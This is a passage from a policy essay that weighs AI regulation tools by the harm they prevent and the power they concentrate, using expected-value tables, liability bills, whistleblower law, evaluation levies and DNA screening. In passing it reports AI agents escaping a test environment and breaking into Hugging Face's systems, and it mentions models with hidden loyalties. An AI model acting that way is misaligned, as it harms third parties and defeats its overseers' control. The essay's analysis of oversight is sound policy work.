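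The lack of a public vote on AI is not enough by itself to condemn it. Nobody voted on whether to build the internet or the smartphone either, and elected legislatures can ban or restrict AI whenever they choose. But Lovely reasonably asks AI developers to get more public consent than the inventors of the smartphone did, because the developers say their technology might kill everyone. His prediction of how the public would vote is less certain, since the answer might depend on whether the question mentioned cures for disease or the loss of jobs.

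The same objection applies to open release. Moonshot's executives made a decision for the whole world when they published Kimi K3 without a public vote, and no later vote can reverse it. People who distrust Anthropic's private judgment have as much reason to distrust Moonshot's. Voters can get a say in such decisions only through laws, including laws that limit what officials may do with AI.

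## Comparing policies by what they prevent and whom they strengthen

Any law that gives voters a say over AI also gives somebody the power to enforce it. A policy is worth adopting when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its direct cost plus the expected harm from any power it concentrates:

harm prevented > direct cost + harm from concentrated power

Suppose a rule for frontier developers cuts the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The rule would then save an expected 1,000 lives a year. If it also raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly abuse of power by 0.01 points, the expected deaths it causes would equal those it prevents, leaving only the compliance cost.

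American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules, which makes it possible to compare deaths with financial harms.

| Cut in yearly chance of catastrophe | Rise in yearly chance of an equally bad abuse of power | Net expected lives saved per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | None | 1,000 | $13 billion |
| 0.01 points | 0.005 points | 500 | $6.5 billion |
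| 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 0 | $0 |
| 0.01 points | 0.02 points | −1,000 | −$13 billion |
| 0.0001 points | None | 10 | $130 million |

The direct cost hardly matters in most of these cases. If ten developers each spend the $10 million a year assumed earlier, the total is $100 million, less than 1% of $13 billion. If the rule concentrates no power, cutting the yearly chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million would be enough to cover that cost. The audit bill matters for competition, but whether the rule does more good than harm depends on the two probabilities.

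Preventing measured present harms is worth more when a rule against catastrophe would barely reduce the risk. A measure that prevented 15% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would save $134 million, slightly more than the rule in the last row would. Preventing 1% of all reported fraud would save $209 million. These sums leave out fake nudes and teenagers' suicides, so a rule against catastrophe would have to reduce the risk by somewhat more than they imply to be worth as much. Present harms also come first when a rule against catastrophe creates nearly as much danger as it removes. But a government can often adopt both measures, and it has to rank them only when they compete for the same money, staff or time in Congress.

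### Uncertain probabilities on both sides

A cut of 0.01 percentage points may be impossible. In a survey about Active Site's trial, biosecurity forecasters estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 before seeing the trial's results. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less. If they are right, no rule could cut the risk by 0.01 points, because the whole risk would be at most half that. At the median forecast of 0.3%, the same cut would remove a thirtieth of the risk, which a good rule might achieve. However, the forecasters' definition included outbreaks that kill far fewer than 10 million people.

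The chance of tyranny is as hard to estimate as the chance of an epidemic. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled coups from which to calculate a frequency, so anyone who dismisses forecasts of epidemics as guesswork should treat forecasts of dictatorship the same way. Fraud and market power are easier to measure because people can count complaints and track prices and market shares. But a concentration index of 2,086 shows only that a few companies dominate the market for models, not how likely one of them is to help somebody seize a government.

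It is more useful to look at what a particular rule lets somebody do. Requiring companies to publish safety plans gives officials little power to abuse, so it would be strange to assume that this requirement raises the risk of tyranny by 0.01 points. Letting officials choose which companies may sell their best models gives them much more. Some measures reduce both dangers, such as auditing a model for hidden loyalties before an army uses it.

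### Discounting, irreversibility and waiting for evidence

Economists usually discount future harm, giving it less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts as 0.23 of a death today, and at 7% it counts as 0.03. If an abusive government killed 100,000 people a year for 50 years, the total would be 5 million deaths without discounting, about 2.6 million at 3% and 1.4 million at 7%. A high discount rate therefore weakens the case against entrenched power much more than the case against an epidemic that might happen before 2030. Longtermists reject discounting lives, which makes both extinction and permanent tyranny look worse.

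Whether lawmakers should wait for evidence before adopting a rule depends on whether they can undo it later. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year on balance and a 30% chance of costing 1,000, and a year of study will reveal which. If lawmakers adopt the rule now and can repeal it, they save an expected 400 lives in the first year and 700 in each later year, because they will keep the rule only if it is good. Acting now is better than waiting, which saves nobody in the first year and an expected 700 a year after that. But if they could never repeal the rule, acting now would save an expected 400 lives every year, and waiting would save more in total by the end of the third year.

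The example assumes that waiting a year would provide an answer. Another year without an epidemic would not provide one, but repeating the laboratory trial or requiring incident reports for a year might. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice if a developer publishes dangerous model weights in the meantime.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with a demanding standard of evidence. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only when serious harm was both foreseeable and imminent. Serious harm means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident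 that caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

The judge makes political abuse less likely, which lowers the second term on the right side of the break-even rule. But a standard of imminence could also exclude the worked case, in which a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths. Although the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, a judge might decide that such an unlikely danger is not imminent.

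### Product liability

Several policies are supposed to protect people without favoring incumbents. Of these, product liability has the most support in Congress. It makes a company pay for injuries that its defective product causes. The victim must show that the company was careless in a negligence case, but not under strict liability.

The bill grows with the harm:

yearly liability = users × chance of harm per user × average damages

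Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, and each case results in $1 million in damages. A company with 100 million users would owe $100 million a year and a company with one million users would owe $1 million, so each would pay $1 per user. A $10 million audit program would cost the large company 10 cents per user and the small one $10. Erick Erickson made this argument in a September column for Townhall, which he says Anthropic's Claude wrote with only a few edits from him. The column adds that Amodei's first pacing essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money.

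Legal defense costs are less proportional. If the small company spends $3 million defending its one case, its total bill quadruples. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn, points out that the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all sue a developer, and that smaller developers may not be able to afford several cases at once.

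Victims also have trouble proving their cases. A family may have the chat log but not the training data, the test results or the internal emails about a known flaw. If victims can prove only one case in five, the developer pays 20 cents for each dollar of harm and has too little reason to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI rules, therefore wants strict liability for catastrophic harm, the standard courts apply to blasting and storing explosives. It also objects that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Its separate product liability bill starts from the finding that courts have treated software inconsistently because product liability law developed for physical goods.

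Two federal proposals would make it easier for victims to prove their claims. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims rely on circumstantial evidence when the kind of harm they suffered ordinarily results from a defect, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Victims claiming a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Blackburn's March 2026 draft would drop that requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable," and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

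The AI LEAD Act could help incumbents because it would let a business that deploys somebody else's model ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach. A start-up that builds on Claude could make that request and leave Anthropic as the defendant, but one that builds on Kimi K3 might have to face the lawsuit alone, since Moonshot AI is in Beijing. A cautious start-up would then have a reason to pay more for an American incumbent's model.

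#### Harms too large to pay for

Liability can deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If each life is valued at $13 million, 10 million deaths would amount to $130 trillion in damage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which would cover about 1.5% of that damage. A start-up worth $50 million would cover almost none of it. The opinion piece argues that insurance and compensation funds have the same limit, because they too depend on somebody being able to pay afterward.

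Compulsory insurance can increase the money available for compensation. American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. A similar pool for AI might cover an attack on a hospital network but not an epidemic. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would put strict liability on the frontier developer, on the grounds that no victim or downstream business could absorb or insure harm on that scale. This would shift the cost to the company best able to prevent the harm, but that company may still be unable to pay.

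Liability can favor companies that are too small to be worth suing. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest work in a separate company with few assets. Liability does apply to rich laboratories with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, which *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* cites as a developer that revenue thresholds miss.

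#### The SAFE AI Act and strangers

Liability is best suited to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was identifiable, the damage was far below what OpenAI could pay, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes civil penalties, which punish violations but need not compensate victims. It also says that states could adopt stronger protections, which could include strict liability.

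A court would have to decide what "unintended" covers. If an agent breaks into a company's computers because its user asked for a file, neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in. If a criminal tells an agent to break in, the user did intend it, so this kind of liability might cover loss of control and leave misuse to other laws. The bill's 18-month delay would not apply to emergency orders from the commerce secretary.

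Other proposals set different standards. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would apply to hacking. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer with good safeguards would have a defense, so victims would again have to find out what happened inside the company.

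At a September 30 hearing, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for faulty products like any other manufacturer, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. The RISE Act of 2025 would instead limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the blueprint does not define "severe" harm, set a standard of care or explain whether compliance would protect a company in court.

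#### What liability has done elsewhere

Courts have decided too few AI cases to measure the effect of liability. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes lawsuits over defamation and wrongful death, one of which had been settled while the others were still under way. It also notes that plaintiffs have recently used product liability claims to get around social media companies' immunity for what users post.

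Evidence on liability for other products is mixed. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. A company attacked by someone else's AI agent has much less control over the danger than a pilot does, so liability may work better for AI than it did for aircraft.

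Medical implants are a more worrying precedent for start-ups. Around 1990, lawsuits over faulty implants spread to large companies that supplied the plastics, and several stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that new implant inventions fell sharply as a result. An AI developer could likewise cut off a small medical company whose fees would never cover the cost of one lawsuit.

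### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a danger before regulators, customers or courts do. A law that bars companies from firing or punishing employees who report dangers costs a start-up almost nothing unless the start-up retaliates. The law also works against concentrated power, because companies find it much harder to keep secrets when any insider can safely talk to the government.

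The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* notes that workers in nuclear power and aviation already have industry-specific protections. Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers violations of federal law and security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, such as a frontier model's weights.

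The bill also covers dangers that break no law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls this the bill's most important feature, since many of the worst risks are still legal. If an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 that a test environment might not contain the company's agents, the warning would have concerned a danger to public safety but perhaps no violation of the law. LawAI, a legal think tank, also thinks the bill fills a significant gap. Khan thinks such protections are among the easiest to legislate because lawmakers can copy older statutes, provided they define the dangers precisely enough for a court.

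California already protects some AI employees under SB 53, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. No one has measured how these laws have affected AI safety. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Protection from retaliation alone probably encourages employees less than a financial reward does.

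However, an employee can report only what somebody has noticed. OpenAI took six days to notice what its agents had done, and a whistleblower would have had nothing to reveal during that time.

### Evaluation funded by a levy

Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an evaluator would still know that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so it may soon be standard for developers to choose and pay their own auditors.

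A levy breaks that link because developers pay into a public fund, and an agency uses the money to hire evaluators or do the testing itself. The strongest evidence for this approach is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors who were centrally funded and randomly assigned filed far fewer false reports. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot attribute the improvement to the funding alone. Khan doubts that the United States needs a private industry of assessors for only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government employees could do the work faster and more independently.

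The money needed is modest. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A levy of 0.1% on AI revenue above $500 million would collect $67.5 million a year from Anthropic at its recent rate of sales. Unlike an audit fee, the levy would rise with the developer's size. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and one with $400 million would pay nothing.

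A flat fee would do the opposite. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would fund a new regulator through charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter too, so how Congress set the fee would matter a great deal to them.

Drug regulation offers evidence of both the benefits and the dangers of such funding. American drug companies have paid fees toward the review of their products since 1992, and small companies can get a waiver for their first application. The Government Accountability Office found that the typical approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But the fees came with deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008)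 found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI agency that got two-thirds of its budget from Anthropic would also hesitate to do anything that reduced Anthropic's sales. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the agency's budget in advance and covering any shortfall from taxes.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This makes a mistake easier to undo, which strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete. Sunset clauses also suit AI because advances in the technology make rules outdated. The charters in Jayapal's proposal would last ten years before a company needed approval again. If training methods kept improving at the rate estimated earlier, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about 30,000-fold in that time.

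Congress has mostly discussed expiry dates for limits on state power. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on building AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the provision (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). This expiry date would have limited how long a weak federal law could displace state laws. The same draft would have doubled the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026).

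The record of expiry dates is discouraging. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, partly to calm fears of abuse, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability lapsed in the fall of 2025. Congress then revived it for a few months, but according to Roll Call, political objections have held up a long-term renewal.

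Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law, and the largest companies employ the most lobbyists. An expiry date therefore works better for a power that officials might abuse, such as emergency authority to block a model, than for a basic protection that companies would like removed. Whistleblowers, for example, need to know that the law will still protect them in three years.

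### Public computing and a research commons

Governments can help others keep up with the leading AI companies instead of restraining those companies. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would share computing power, engineering staff and access to the best models. Scientists could then work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory.

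The United States has taken small steps in this direction. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A pilot program has given hundreds of research projects access to computers, data and models since 2024. California's SB 53 started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though the state still has to fund it. The Great American AI Act would have set up shared facilities where public and private laboratories could test AI systems together.

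Spent entirely on computing, the task force's proposed annual budget would pay for about 25,000 chips running all year at $2 an hour each, or three training runs of 10²⁶ operations. By October 2026, Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 120 times as much per year. Konwinski accepts that a commons cannot match the leading laboratories and hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to methods the companies overlook. DeepSeek-V3 offers some support for that hope, since a year of the proposed budget would pay for its final training run about 80 times.

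A commons is more likely to help with safety and independent checking than to reduce market concentration. Researchers could use it to reproduce companies' results, look for hidden behavior in models and test new safeguards. If the commons rented its chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, much of the money would go to companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power. If it trained a model close to the frontier, its managers would face the same decision about publishing the weights as Moonshot did. Nobody has measured whether the American pilot has reduced concentration, but any effect must be slight at its present size.

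### Patching software and screening DNA orders

Some defenses stop an attack no matter which AI model the attacker used. They don't require anyone to decide who may build AI, so they avoid most of the conflict over concentrated power.

Software patching is the clearest example. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Hospitals had not installed the fix, and Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic security practice could have prevented the damage to the health service. An open-weight model can now turn some published fixes into working attacks for about $1,000, so two months is far too long to leave a fix uninstalled.

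Governments could pay for software updates in hospitals and town halls, replace machines that no longer receive fixes, and support the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Power becomes concentrated only if one company decides which defenders get the best tool for finding software flaws, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A public body could make that choice instead, using published criteria.

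Biology has a similar checkpoint. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also costs AI developers nothing, and DNA companies can get some screening software for free.

Tests show that current screening has gaps and that companies can close some of them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs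 most likely to work. Screening still fails if an attacker can find one supplier that doesn't screen, so the law needs to require every supplier to do it, preferably in every country.

In the worked example, a screening law that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.001 points would save 100 expected lives a year. It would be worth as much as a licensing system that cut the chance by 0.01 points but raised the chance of an equally bad abuse by 0.009 points, because the screening law would add very little to anyone's power over AI.

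### The instruments compared

In the table, "measured" means someone has counted a relevant effect in AI or in the comparable field named, and "argued" means the entry depends on reasoning or forecasts. A measurement from another field shows that an effect is possible but doesn't show how large it would be for AI.

| Instrument | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
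| Rules on conduct, such as fraud and sexual images | Faster removal under legal pressure (measured on X) | Little effect (argued) | Little effect on AI developers (argued) |
| Product liability | Mixed effect on safety (measured for small aircraft) | Weak where damages exceed assets (argued) | Can cut off small customers (measured for medical implants) |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees expose wrongdoing (measured for corporate fraud) | Earlier warnings (argued) | Slight reduction (argued) |
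| Safety plans and audits with size thresholds | Little effect (argued) | Some reduction (argued) | Small increase, more if thresholds are low (argued) |
| Evaluation with central funding | More honest reports and less pollution (measured for Gujarat factories) | Better detection of danger (argued) | Less influence for developers (argued) |
| Pre-deployment approval | Little effect (argued) | Could stop a dangerous release (argued) | Large increase if officials judge market need (measured for airlines) |
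| Pacing and waiting periods | Little effect (argued) | More time for safety work (argued) | Depends on whether the limits also bind followers (argued) |
| Limits on publishing weights | Little effect (argued) | Reduction only while no equal model is available (argued) | Increase, since customers lose cheaper models (price gap measured) |
| Expiry dates | Protection can lapse (measured for cyber information sharing) | Easier correction, but possible gaps (argued) | Weak limit on official power (measured for surveillance) |
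| Public computing and a research commons | Little direct effect (argued) | More safety research (argued) | Slight reduction at present budgets (argued) |
| Software patching | Blocks known attacks (measured for WannaCry) | Some reduction (argued) | Little effect if access to tools is fair (argued) |
| DNA synthesis screening | Little effect (argued) | Catches most redesigned sequences (measured in tests), so fewer attacks (argued) | Little effect on AI developers (argued) |
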